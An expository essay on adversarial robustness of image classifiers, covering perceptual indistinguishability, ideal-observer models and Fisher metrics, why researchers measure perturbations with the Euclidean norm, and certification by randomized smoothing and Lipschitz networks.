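"Indistinguishable" most naturally means that a person cannot tell two images apart when they are side by side. Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, starts from a definition by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Two inputs are indiscriminable to a subject at a given time if the subject cannot, at that time, acquire or use the knowledge that they are distinct. Kamberov calls an input a Doppelgänger of x if it differs from x but the subject cannot discriminate between them. One example is a pair of cat pictures that most people cannot tell apart, although the image classifier MobileNetV2 labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian".

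This relation is reflexive, because nobody can tell an image from itself, and symmetric, because the order of the two images makes no difference. It would also be transitive if, whenever A matches B and B matches C, A had to match C. That often fails. Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis*, took an example from experiments with weights. People could not tell 10 grams from 11, or 11 from 12, but easily told 10 from 12. He wrote the result as A = B, B = C, A < C, and called it an intolerable conflict with the law of contradiction. In his view, mathematicians had to invent the continuum of numbers to escape from it, by supposing that A and B do differ and that our senses are too crude to register it. (The third weight even gives the difference away: 11 grams matches 12 grams and 10 grams does not.)

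Economists faced the same problem with preferences. They generally assumed that indifference was transitive, which let them sort goods into classes that a person values equally. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the assumption because people cannot discriminate perfectly between levels of utility. Someone who prefers coffee with one lump of sugar to coffee with five may be unable to taste any difference between neighbouring cups in a row of 401 that runs from one lump to five in steps of a hundredth of a lump. *Weighted Utilitarianism Edgeworth and the Market* concludes that any just-noticeable difference (JND) above zero makes indifference intransitive, so the standard theory of choice is an idealisation in which the JND is zero.

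Matching is sometimes transitive, though. Kamberov notes that studies of metamers, physically different stimuli that look the same, assume that it is. This is reasonable in colour vision, because two lights match if and only if they produce equal responses in the three types of cone in the eye, and equality is transitive. The observer sees no difference because the eye doesn't register one, even if the physical difference is large. By contrast, the difference between the weights does register, but too weakly to be detected reliably, and several such differences add up to a noticeable one.

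### Weber's law and the length of a chain

Weber's law is a rule about weak differences of this kind: the JND is a constant fraction k of the starting value. Kamberov writes w = 1 + k and counts x and y as matching when

x/w < y < x · w.

Poincaré's weights of 10, 11 and 12 grams fit k = 0.15, or w = 1.15, because 11/10 = 1.10 and 12/11 ≈ 1.09 are below 1.15, while 12/10 = 1.20 is above it. Steps that multiply the weight by slightly less than 1.15 can continue indefinitely, and 33 of them lead from 10 grams to a kilogram (1.15³³ ≈ 100.7). Each weight in this chain is indistinguishable from the next, though nobody would confuse 10 grams with a kilogram. In the supplement to the paper, Kamberov proves by induction that under Weber's law such a chain joins any two values in an interval.

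The number of steps between two inputs can serve as a distance. In what Kamberov calls the discrimination graph, each possible input is a dot, and a line joins any two inputs that match. The distance between two inputs is the smallest number of lines connecting them, or infinity if no route exists. So 10 and 11 grams are one step apart, 10 and 12 grams are two, and 10 grams and a kilogram are 33. Kamberov rescales a distance d to d/(1 + d) to keep the values between 0 and 1, so these distances become 1/2, 2/3 and 33/34.

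All matching pairs are close by this measure because Kamberov defines it that way. A change of a tenth of a JND and a change of nine tenths both count as one step, so the distance holds no more information than the yes-or-no answers it is computed from. For images, someone would have to collect or predict those answers for an enormous number of pairs.

Taking logarithms turns the Weber relation into |log x − log y| < log w, so two weights match when they lie within a fixed distance of each other on a logarithmic scale. A matching relation can therefore fail to be transitive even when matching just means being closer than a fixed radius under an ordinary distance.

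### Every classifier separates a matching pair somewhere

Consider a chain of images in which a person can't distinguish each image from the next. If a classifier gives the two ends of the chain different labels, the label must change somewhere along it, so two neighboring images that look the same to a person get different labels. If such chains join all images to one another, every classifier that uses two or more labels separates some indistinguishable pair. No training method can prevent this, because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

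The result changes if there are gaps in the range of inputs. With w = 1.15, suppose all the weights lie either between 10 and 20 grams or between 30 and 60. The ratio of 30 to 20 is 1.5, which exceeds w, so no chain crosses the gap, and a classifier that labels the two groups "light" and "heavy" never separates a matching pair. It is the only classifier with two labels that does this, apart from the one that swaps the names. In general, Kamberov shows that if the inputs fall into p groups with no chains between them, robust classifiers exist for any number of labels up to p, but no more.

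Any CIFAR-10 picture can be turned into any other by changing one value by one level at a time. Each picture has 3,072 values stored with 8 bits each, so two pictures can differ by at most 255 levels per value, and the change takes at most 783,360 steps. Probably no one could see any single step. Every classifier that uses both "cat" and "truck" must therefore give different labels to some pair of pictures that no person can tell apart.

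A person who had to label every frame of a slow cross-fade from a cat to a truck would at some point call one frame a cat and the next a truck. In practice people would waver, and the share of "cat" answers would fall gradually from 100% to 0% over many frames. Giving different labels to two frames that look the same is a mistake only if both frames have a right answer, and frames halfway between a cat and a truck don't have one.

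Kamberov also derives a link between robustness and accuracy for inputs that do fall into separate groups. Suppose every input's Doppelgängers make up at least 1% of that input's class, and a classifier mislabels less than 1% of each class. The classifier then cannot mislabel all of an input's Doppelgängers, so every input it mislabels has a Doppelgänger that it labels correctly. The argument is sound, but its condition is very hard for photographs to meet, because the pictures that match a particular photograph of a cat are surely a tiny share of all pictures of cats.

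### The same chains in Euclidean distance

Replacing "a person cannot tell x from y" with "x and y are less than ε apart" gives a relation that is also reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. For example, if ε = 0.5 and three pictures are spaced 0.4 apart along a straight line, each neighboring pair is less than ε apart, but the outer two are 0.8 apart.

The chains are short. If two random points in the pixel box have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared difference in each value averages 1/6. Over 3,072 values, the squared differences sum to about 512, so the points are about 22.6 apart and joining them takes 46 steps of 0.5. Even the two most distant corners of the box, such as all black and all white, are 55.4 apart, or 111 steps.

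Kamberov argues that there is no evidence that lp norms can fully describe Doppelgängers, and that perceptual neighbourhoods do not behave like the neighbourhoods of a metric space. But the fact that indistinguishability is not transitive does not count against the Euclidean ball, because being within a fixed Euclidean distance is not transitive either. The ball is wrong only if it includes images that people can tell from the original or leaves out too many that they cannot.

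A classifier that was ε-robust at every point of the box, however small ε is, would have to give the same label to both ends of every chain, and so to every picture. Only a program like the one that answers "frog" to everything can do this. Researchers therefore ask for robustness around data points, the pictures in a dataset, and let the classifier change its answer between them. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, the score researchers report is an average over the data distribution, with no guarantee for the worst case.

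This weaker demand is consistent as long as the balls around differently labelled data points do not overlap, so those points must be at least 2ε apart. For ε = 0.5 that distance is 1, and two CIFAR-10 pictures that differ by 25 levels in every value are already 5.4 apart. For the relation "a person cannot tell them apart", differently labelled data points must be at least three steps apart in Kamberov's graph, because a picture that a person could not tell from either would have to be given both labels.

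The 6 and the 5 that differ in one pixel break the Euclidean condition if the radius is large enough, and come close to breaking it otherwise. Changing one pixel of a greyscale image moves it by an l2 distance of at most 1, so any ball around the 6 with a radius above 1 contains the 5. A classifier that is robust on that ball must mislabel one of the two digits.

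## For what kind of observer would Euclidean distance be exactly right?

Vision scientists often compare people with an ideal observer, an imaginary viewer who receives noisy information and makes the best possible use of it. With one simple kind of noise, the changes this viewer fails to detect exactly fill a Euclidean ball. Researchers have measured differences between human vision and this case.

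### Equal and independent noise on every value

Suppose the viewer never receives a picture x itself, only a noisy copy r. Each value in r is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability density of r is then proportional to

exp(−‖r − x‖₂² / 2σ²).

The squared errors of the separate values add up in the exponent, which is how the l2 norm enters.

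Now suppose r might have come from either x or the changed picture z = x + δ, with equal chances. The best rule is to choose the picture that makes r more probable. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

log [p(r|z) / p(r|x)] = (‖r − x‖₂² − ‖r − z‖₂²) / 2σ² = (δᵀ(r − x) − ½‖δ‖₂²) / σ².

The viewer should choose whichever picture is nearer to r in Euclidean distance, as the middle expression shows. The last expression depends on r only through the number δᵀ(r − x). To compute it, the viewer multiplies each value's deviation from x by the change expected there and adds up the products. This is template matching, which *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* describes as the ideal way to detect a pattern added to white noise, meaning noise that is independent and equal across values, as it is here.

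If the picture is x, the number δᵀ(r − x) averages 0, and if it is z, the average is ‖δ‖₂². The standard deviation is σ‖δ‖₂ in both cases. The viewer therefore has to tell apart two bell curves of the same width, one shifted against the other. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, define the discriminability index d' ("d-prime") for such curves as the distance between their means divided by their standard deviation. Here it is

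d' = ‖δ‖₂ / σ.

At d' = 1 the two curves share 62% of their area. (Randomized smoothing, the certification method of Cohen and colleagues, relies on the same overlap of two shifted Gaussians.)

In a two-interval forced-choice task, the viewer receives a noisy copy of each picture and has to say which one is the changed picture. The best rule, as Das and Geisler explain, is to pick the copy with the larger likelihood ratio, which here means the larger template response. The difference between the two responses, changed minus unchanged, averages ‖δ‖₂². Its standard deviation is √2 · σ‖δ‖₂, because both copies contribute noise. The viewer is right whenever the difference is positive, so

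P(correct) = Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. For σ = 0.5:

| l2 norm of δ | d' | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 76% |
| 1 | 2 | 92% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 98% |

With the usual 75% criterion, the JND is 0.954σ for every picture and every direction of change, so the changes below it form a ball. A stricter criterion of 54% reduces the radius to 0.14σ, but the shape is a ball for any criterion above 50%.

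Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is severe, because that is half the range of pixel values. Yet this viewer notices a change of 2.3 levels in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture about three times in four. Averaging over the picture's 3,072 values divides the noise by √3,072, or about 55, which reduces it to 2.3 levels, the same size as the change. Averaging doesn't help the viewer detect a change to a single value, so that change must be as large as the original noise to be noticed equally often.

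The viewer also knows in advance what change to look for, which people usually don't. If every direction of δ is equally likely instead, the viewer's best strategy is to pick the noisy copy that is further from the original. Accuracy still depends only on ‖δ‖₂/σ, because neither the noise nor the strategy favours any direction, so the changes below the JND still form a ball. But the JND for a CIFAR-10 picture rises from 0.95σ to about 8.7σ, which makes the ball about nine times as wide.

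People also use the available information imperfectly. In *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, Abbey and Eckstein (2014) had five people judge whether a small blurred spot was present at a marked place in a noisy image. They computed efficiency by dividing the contrast an ideal observer would need by the contrast the person needed, and squaring the result. Average efficiency was 35% in white noise and up to 59% in noise with other textures. At 35%, a person needs 1.7 times as much contrast as the ideal observer. Euclidean distance would still be right, but only if this factor were the same for every possible change. People would then behave like an ideal observer with a larger σ.

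### Correlated noise and unequal sensitivity

The errors in neighbouring pixels might be related. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, with the variance of each value's error on the diagonal and the covariances between errors elsewhere. The same derivation now gives

d' = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance. The metric matrix is M = Σ⁻¹, and the identity matrix divided by σ² is the special case with independent, equal noise.

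If the errors in two grey pixels both have standard deviation σ and their correlation is 0.8, brightening both pixels by σ gives d' = 1.05, while brightening one and darkening the other by σ gives d' = 3.16. With independent errors, both changes would give 1.41. Positively correlated errors often brighten the two pixels together, which makes a change that brightens both harder to detect.

Unequal sensitivity has a similar effect. If the eye first passes the picture through a fixed linear filter A, and independent noise with standard deviation σ is added afterwards, then M = AᵀA/σ². With either correlated noise or a filter, M is the same for every picture, so one linear change of coordinates makes the distance Euclidean again. Researchers could filter all their images once and keep using the l2 norm.

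Human vision has something like such a filter. The contrast sensitivity function describes how faint a striped pattern people can detect, depending on how many stripes fit into one degree of the visual field. Sensitivity is highest at a few stripes per degree and drops steeply for finer patterns. At around 50 or 60 stripes per degree, people cannot see the stripes at any contrast. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* includes a model observer that applies this function to both the image and the template before matching them. For this observer, a coarse and a fine pattern with the same l2 norm can have very different values of d'.

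As detail gets finer, sensitivity falls off faster for colour than for brightness. For this reason, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, proposed a measure of image difference that blurs the colour channels before comparing two images but leaves brightness sharp. The Euclidean metric gives a red–green checkerboard of single pixels the same weight as a light–dark one with the same l2 norm.

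### Noise or gain that depends on the picture

A filter cannot account for everything if the viewer's sensitivity changes from one picture to the next. In general, a picture x produces some internal response r, such as the firing rates of a group of neurons, with probability p(r|x). The Fisher information matrix at x is

I(x) = E[ ∇log p(r|x) · ∇log p(r|x)ᵀ ],

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the pixel values and E is the average over responses. The gradient measures how quickly a response becomes more or less probable as the picture changes. Where gradients are typically large, even a small perturbation shifts the distribution of responses noticeably. For small δ,

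d' ≈ √(δᵀI(x)δ),

so the Fisher information serves as the metric matrix M(x). Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, use this quantity as a measure of how well an ideal observer could detect a small distortion. When the response has mean f(x) and Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance Σ, they give the matrix as J(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹J(x), where J(x) contains the derivatives of f. If f leaves the picture unchanged and the noise is white, this is again the Euclidean metric divided by σ².

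Weber's law provides a one-pixel example. Suppose the response to a value v is log v, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The derivative of log v is 1/v, so M(v) = 1/(0.1v)², which is 2,500 at v = 0.2 and about 156 at v = 0.8. An increase of 0.02 at v = 0.2 is then as visible as an increase of 0.08 at v = 0.8.

Replacing v by log v would make this distance Euclidean, and in one dimension some such replacement always exists. In two or more dimensions it usually doesn't, for the same reason that no flat map of the Earth gets every distance right. Greengard, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models*, state that coordinates that make perceptual distance Euclidean exist only if the metric has zero curvature. Even then, experimenters would have to know how the noise varies, which is what they are trying to measure, before they could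 find the coordinates.

Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) measured how M(x) varies with colour in people, in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*. They showed eight participants three objects at a time, two of the same colour and one of a different colour but equal luminance, and asked for the odd one out. They fitted a noise covariance matrix that varied smoothly with colour to 6,000 trials from each participant, then tested the fitted thresholds on another 6,000 trials each. Thresholds were lowest near the grey of the background and rose with distance from it. Around each reference colour, they formed roughly an ellipse that tended to be longest in the direction away from grey. Hong and colleagues point out that a change in the noise and a change in the strength of the response can produce the same thresholds, but M(x) depends on the starting colour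 in both cases.

Texture has a similar effect, called masking. People are more likely to miss a faint perturbation on a busy background, such as gravel, than on a smooth one, such as a clear sky. Saini and colleagues derived a matrix M(x) from a neural network without human labels and found that its values fell as the local contrast of a photograph rose, with a rank correlation of −0.86. They also discuss two versions of one photograph with almost equal PSNR values, 21.6 decibels for the one with compression artefacts and 21.3 for the one with colour noise. Viewers gave the first an average quality score of 1.66 and the second 4.47, where higher is better. Both changes were well above the threshold of visibility, so these scores compare severity and do not measure what people fail to see.

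A classifier has its own Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast its output probabilities change as the picture changes. In *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) attack a network by moving the picture in the direction with the most weight in this matrix, while limiting the l2 norm of the perturbation. The attack goes unnoticed if that direction has little weight in the viewer's matrix.

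### How much of the invisible region a ball can cover

Scale M(x) so that a change of one JND has a perceived size of 1. Because M(x) is symmetric, it has n perpendicular directions e₁, …, eₙ of length 1, its eigenvectors, with M(x)eᵢ = λᵢeᵢ. The numbers λᵢ are its eigenvalues. Any perturbation is a combination δ = c₁e₁ + … + cₙeₙ, so

‖δ‖₂² = c₁² + … + cₙ² and δᵀM(x)δ = λ₁c₁² + … + λₙcₙ².

Replacing every λᵢ by the smallest eigenvalue can only lower the second sum, and replacing every λᵢ by the largest can only raise it. Taking square roots gives

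√λmin · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √(δᵀM(x)δ) ≤ √λmax · ‖δ‖₂.

Every change with an l2 norm below 1/√λmax is therefore below the JND, and in this sense invisible, whatever its direction. But in the least sensitive directions, changes stay invisible up to a norm of 1/√λmin. The two limits are equal only if all the eigenvalues are equal, which is the Euclidean case.

Suppose the extreme eigenvalues are 1 and 100. Every change in the ball of radius 0.1 is invisible, and some changes stay invisible up to a length of 1. A ball of radius 0.5 includes changes of five JNDs but still leaves out some that nobody would notice. In two dimensions, the ball of radius 0.1 covers a tenth of the ellipse of invisible changes. For a CIFAR-10 picture with half of its 3,072 eigenvalues at 1 and half at 100, the ball fills only 10⁻¹⁵³⁶ of the ellipsoid's volume. Testing a classifier's robustness on that ball therefore covers almost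 none of the changes that a person would miss.

Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so its visibility depends on the average eigenvalue, which is 50.5 here. Nearly every sample of noise would reach threshold at a length of about 0.14, so an experimenter who tested only noise would wrongly conclude that direction makes no difference.

The largest eigenvalue also varies between pictures. A radius that keeps changes invisible in a picture of gravel may be too large for one of a clear sky, so a single radius for a whole dataset has to be small enough for the picture in which changes are easiest to see.

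The analysis so far assumes that M(x) is constant over the length of the perturbation. In the example with a logarithmic response, the matrix at v = 0.2 gives d' = 1 for an increase of 0.02, and the exact value is 0.95. For an increase of 0.2, which doubles the pixel value, it gives 10, and the exact value is 6.9. Greengard and colleagues likewise justify using a single covariance matrix for two stimuli partly because experimenters present stimuli that are close together. The approximation is least reliable in directions with small eigenvalues, because a perturbation long enough to be visible there may change the picture, and therefore M, considerably.

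### Finding the most and least visible directions

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) avoided measuring a person's thresholds in every direction. They computed M(x) for several models of vision and tested people on only two directions per picture and model, the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which they called eigen-distortions. According to the model, the first should be the most visible change of a given l2 norm and the second the least visible. If human thresholds follow the model, they are proportional to 1/√λ, so the threshold for the second should be √(λmax/λmin) times the threshold for the first.

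The matrix is too large to store, but a computer can multiply it by an image without storing it. Berardino and colleagues started with white noise and repeatedly multiplied it by the matrix, rescaling the result each time, until it converged to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax. They then subtracted λmax from the matrix's diagonal entries and repeated the procedure to find the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

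The experiment used six photographs. On each trial, an observer saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order with a half-second blank between them, and chose the more distorted one. The observer's 75% threshold for each distortion was estimated from 120 trials. A model does well on this test if people's threshold for the distortion it predicts to be least visible is many times their threshold for the one it predicts to be most visible. The score uses only the human thresholds, so a model can pick good distortions and still predict the wrong ratio between their thresholds. Euclidean distance predicts a ratio of 1.

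Berardino, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Visibility of eigen-distortions of hierarchical models*, report figures for one observer. They fitted two neural networks and a model called On-Off to the same collection of human ratings of distorted images, then compared the networks with On-Off. On-Off imitates the early stages of the visual pathway. It divides each response first by the local brightness and then by the local contrast, an operation called gain control that produces masking.

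| Model | Correlation with human ratings | Threshold for least visible ÷ threshold for most visible |
|---|---|---|
| On-Off | 0.83 | 380 |
| Network with batch normalisation | 0.86 | 13 |
| Network with local response normalisation | 0.86 | 4.6 |

The ratios are averages over the six photographs, computed on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 380 in l2 norm is about 52 decibels of PSNR. Any Euclidean ball large enough to contain the On-Off model's least visible distortion at its threshold also contains the model's most visible distortion at 380 times its threshold. Since no model is likely to have identified the directions a person is most and least sensitive to, the full range is probably wider. One observer and six photographs are too few to determine the ratio precisely, but even the weakest model produced directions whose thresholds differed by more than a factor of four.

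The full study had more observers, 19, and ranked the models similarly. The three models with some form of gain control did better than both a four-layer network and a version of the object-recognition network VGG16 that the researchers had fitted to the ratings. A separate experiment with 10 observers tested six layers of the ordinary VGG16, and the early layers matched people better than the deep ones. Berardino and colleagues plot the results for these layers on an axis that corresponds to ratios from about 13 to 67.

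The networks' good correlations with the ratings had not revealed their weakness because the rated images contained only a limited set of distortions, such as noise and compression. Models can make similar predictions for those distortions but different predictions for image changes that were not in the set.

Feather and colleagues extended the method to choose the two distortions on which a group of models disagree most. They applied it to the On-Off model and three simpler versions of it. For each model, they scaled the two distortions until the model was equally sensitive to both. If the model matches human vision, the two should look equally strong. For two of the simpler versions, one distortion was obvious and the other invisible. Both were visible for the full model and for the simplest version, which has no gain control and had been the least accurate of the four in the earlier experiments.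 Feather and colleagues judged the images by eye and measured no thresholds, so their comparison is weak evidence for preferring any of these models.

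## Why do researchers choose the Euclidean metric?

Vision scientists have good evidence that people see some directions of change far better than others. Most robustness researchers still use norms that ignore this, and few justify the choice by citing human vision. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, measured perturbations with an lp norm of the pixel values. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception. Half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

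Following earlier papers helps readers, who can compare two robust accuracies only if both refer to the same norm and radius. But it adds no evidence that the Euclidean metric matches what people see. Szegedy and colleagues, who started the practice, tested no observers, and Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work for the claim that the metric matches perception. Shi-Garrier and colleagues call the metric natural without arguing for it. Sen and colleagues point out that if the norm is wrong, attackers may waste effort on changes that a human inspector spots at once. Defenders may also feel safe from changes with a large norm that the inspector would miss.

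The mathematical reasons are stronger. They concern what researchers can compute and prove, so they would hold even if Euclidean distance had no relation to how visible a change is to people.

### What the dot product makes easy

A researcher who doesn't know which changes people see best might want a norm that treats every direction alike. Only the l2 norm and its multiples do this. Any perturbation can be rotated onto any other of the same l2 length, so a norm that rotations leave unchanged must give both the same size. This choice still makes an assumption about eyesight, that all directions are equally visible, and the experiments with eigen-distortions contradict it.

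The next advantage concerns attacks. An attacker usually tries to raise the classifier's loss ℓ, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. For a small perturbation,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)ᵀδ,

where the gradient ∇ℓ(x) lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. The product ∇ℓ(x)ᵀδ is at most ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches this maximum when δ points along the gradient. People often call the gradient the direction of steepest ascent, but it is steepest only per unit of Euclidean length. Other norms have other steepest directions. For a gradient of (3, −4) and a radius of 0.05:

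| Norm | Best small step | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | (0, −0.05) | 0.20 |
| l2 | (0.03, −0.04) | 0.25 |
| l∞ | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.35 |

The Euclidean metric makes the steepest direction easy to compute because its matrix is the identity, so the direction is just the gradient ∇ℓ(x). With a general metric matrix M, the steepest direction is M⁻¹∇ℓ(x), and finding it means solving n linear equations at every step of the attack. For an ImageNet picture, n is 150,528.

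Most attacks take many small steps, and a step can leave the ball. Vérine and Delattre, in *Projet IA*, a set of course slides, write the l2 version of a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η∇ℓ(xₜ)).

Here η sets the step size, and Π moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For a Euclidean ball, Π only has to shorten the perturbation: if its length exceeds ε, d becomes εd/‖d‖₂. With a radius of 0.05, the perturbation (0.06, −0.08) has length 0.1 and shrinks to (0.03, −0.04). For an ellipsoid, the nearest point usually lies in a different direction, and the attacker has to find it numerically. (Clipping the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 afterwards does no harm, because it moves each value closer to the original and so never leaves the ball.)

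The simplest classifiers require no search at all. A linear classifier with two labels computes wᵀx + b and picks a label by its sign, so a flat boundary separates the labels. The Euclidean distance from x to that boundary is

|wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₂,

and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is −(wᵀx + b)w/‖w‖₂². Take w = (3, −4), b = 2.05 and the picture (0.20, 0.60). The score is 0.25, the distance is 0.25/5 = 0.05, and the perturbation is (−0.03, 0.04). *DeepFool* (2015) extends this to neural networks. Its algorithm treats the network as linear around the current picture, jumps to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The length of the total perturbation estimates the distance to the network's real boundary, though a closer point may exist that the search missed.

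Other norms offer these conveniences too. In l∞, the attacker steps by the sign of the gradient and projects by clipping each entry of the perturbation to between −ε and ε. The l∞ distance to a linear boundary is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖₁, or about 0.036 in the example. The l2 norm has a clearer advantage when researchers want to prove properties of a whole network.

### From a margin to a certified radius

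A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖F(z) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖z − x‖₂.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this bound yields a certificate, a radius within which the label provably cannot change. Let F return one score per label, and let the margin be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The gap shrinks fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. A change of length s in the scores can therefore close a gap of at most √2 · s, and the label stays the same within

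R = margin / (L√2).

For scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and L = 1, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49.

A small L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L for the whole network. The constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.49 to 0.0005, though the network may be far more stable than this L implies.

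Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices preserve every l2 length, so a long chain of them doesn't shrink the differences between pictures. They also form a large, continuous family that training can search. Matrices that preserve every l1 or l∞ length can only reorder the values and flip some of their signs, which leaves almost nothing to learn. This is a mathematical reason to prefer l2. Brau and colleagues add that training must also reward large margins, because a network with tiny margins has correct but useless certificates.

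### How randomized smoothing produces a ball

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose Lipschitz constant nobody can usefully bound. The procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* runs as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of each copy.
2. Let the original classifier label each copy.
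3. Return the most common label. The smoothed classifier is this vote.
4. Use the votes to compute a lower bound pA on the probability of the winning label and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other label.
5. Certify the radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. The smoothed classifier gives the same label to x and every picture within 0.32 of it.

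To see why, move the picture by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap in the way that limits an ideal observer. In the two-label case, the proof asks which original classifier would lose the most votes from this move, given that it had a share pA before. The answer is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, whose share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

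In the example, the share drops from 90% to 68% when δ has length 0.2, and to 50%, a tie, at 0.32. Every other classifier with the same starting share keeps at least as large a share at each length. Cohen and colleagues also prove that for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its label. The perturbations that pA and pB can certify therefore form exactly a Euclidean ball.

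The ball comes from the noise, which is equal and independent across values. If the noise had covariance matrix Σ instead, a linear change of coordinates would turn the same proof into

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

which describes an ellipsoid. Someone who knew the human metric matrix M, and found it to be the same for all pictures, could choose noise with a covariance proportional to M⁻¹ and certify a region with the shape of what people miss. So the theorem makes Euclidean certificates convenient without giving any reason to think that the Euclidean ball is the right region.

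Classifiers can handle more noise in larger pictures. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224 by 224 picture into a 56 by 56 one and divides the noise by four, so a classifier can handle four times the σ on the larger picture. For the same pA and pB, R is then also four times as large, matching the √n scaling that keeps the change per value constant.

### What researchers can certify now

The number of noisy copies limits the radius. With 10,000 copies and an allowed error rate of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote proves only that pA is at least 0.9993, which makes R at most 3.2σ. At σ = 0.25 nobody can certify a radius above 0.80, while at σ = 1 the noise destroys much of the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, show the effect on CIFAR-10. Their table gives one existing method 57% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, but nothing at radius 1. With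 σ = 1, the same method reaches 32% at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 1. (Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.)

Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to set σ for each picture. They prove that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant within the certified ball, which the second network's certificate guarantees. On CIFAR-10, their method certifies 45% of pictures at radius 0.5 and 3% at radius 2.5. It takes about 23 seconds per picture on one graphics card, compared with 14 for ordinary smoothing.

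Another improvement is to clean each noisy copy before classifying it, using a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the cleaned pictures still differ from real ones because the model estimates the noise incorrectly. They searched for the noise that led to the most damaging errors and trained the classifier on the results.

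Researchers have also scaled up the deterministic alternative. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of one and two billion parameters with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They keep the matrices orthogonal throughout training and combine information from neighbouring positions by shifting part of the data sideways, which leaves l2 lengths unchanged.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
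|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Smoothing with a chosen σ per picture, 2025 | 61 | 48 | 17 |
| Smoothing with a denoiser and harder training, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 | – | 22 | – |

These figures are not perfectly comparable. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 pictures, which leaves a standard error of about five percentage points, and used different noise levels for small and large radii, whereas Sun and colleagues used one system for every radius.

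The Lipschitz network certifies far fewer pictures, but its guarantee has no chance of error and needs only one pass through the network, while smoothing needs thousands. It certifies more pictures at a smaller radius, reaching 41% on ImageNet at 36/255, or 0.14. On CIFAR-10, with extra generated pictures for training, the best version certifies 82% at that radius and 56% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues chose 36/255 because work on Lipschitz networks usually uses it, and a radius of 1 because work on smoothing does, so convention sets the radius as well as the norm. One obstacle to further progress is that attention, the central operation of most current large models, is not Lipschitz. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer, the type of network built on attention, with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

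Researchers who want an l∞ guarantee often prove an l2 guarantee first. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting smoothing certificates with norm inequalities gives leading results for l∞. The conversion divides the radius by √n, where n is the number of pixel values in the image, so an l2 radius of 1 on ImageNet becomes an l∞ radius of only 0.66 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

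### Comparing the Euclidean metric with the classifier's own

Shi-Garrier and colleagues use the geometry more directly than a certificate does. They train the classifier to keep the length of the change in its output proportional to the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

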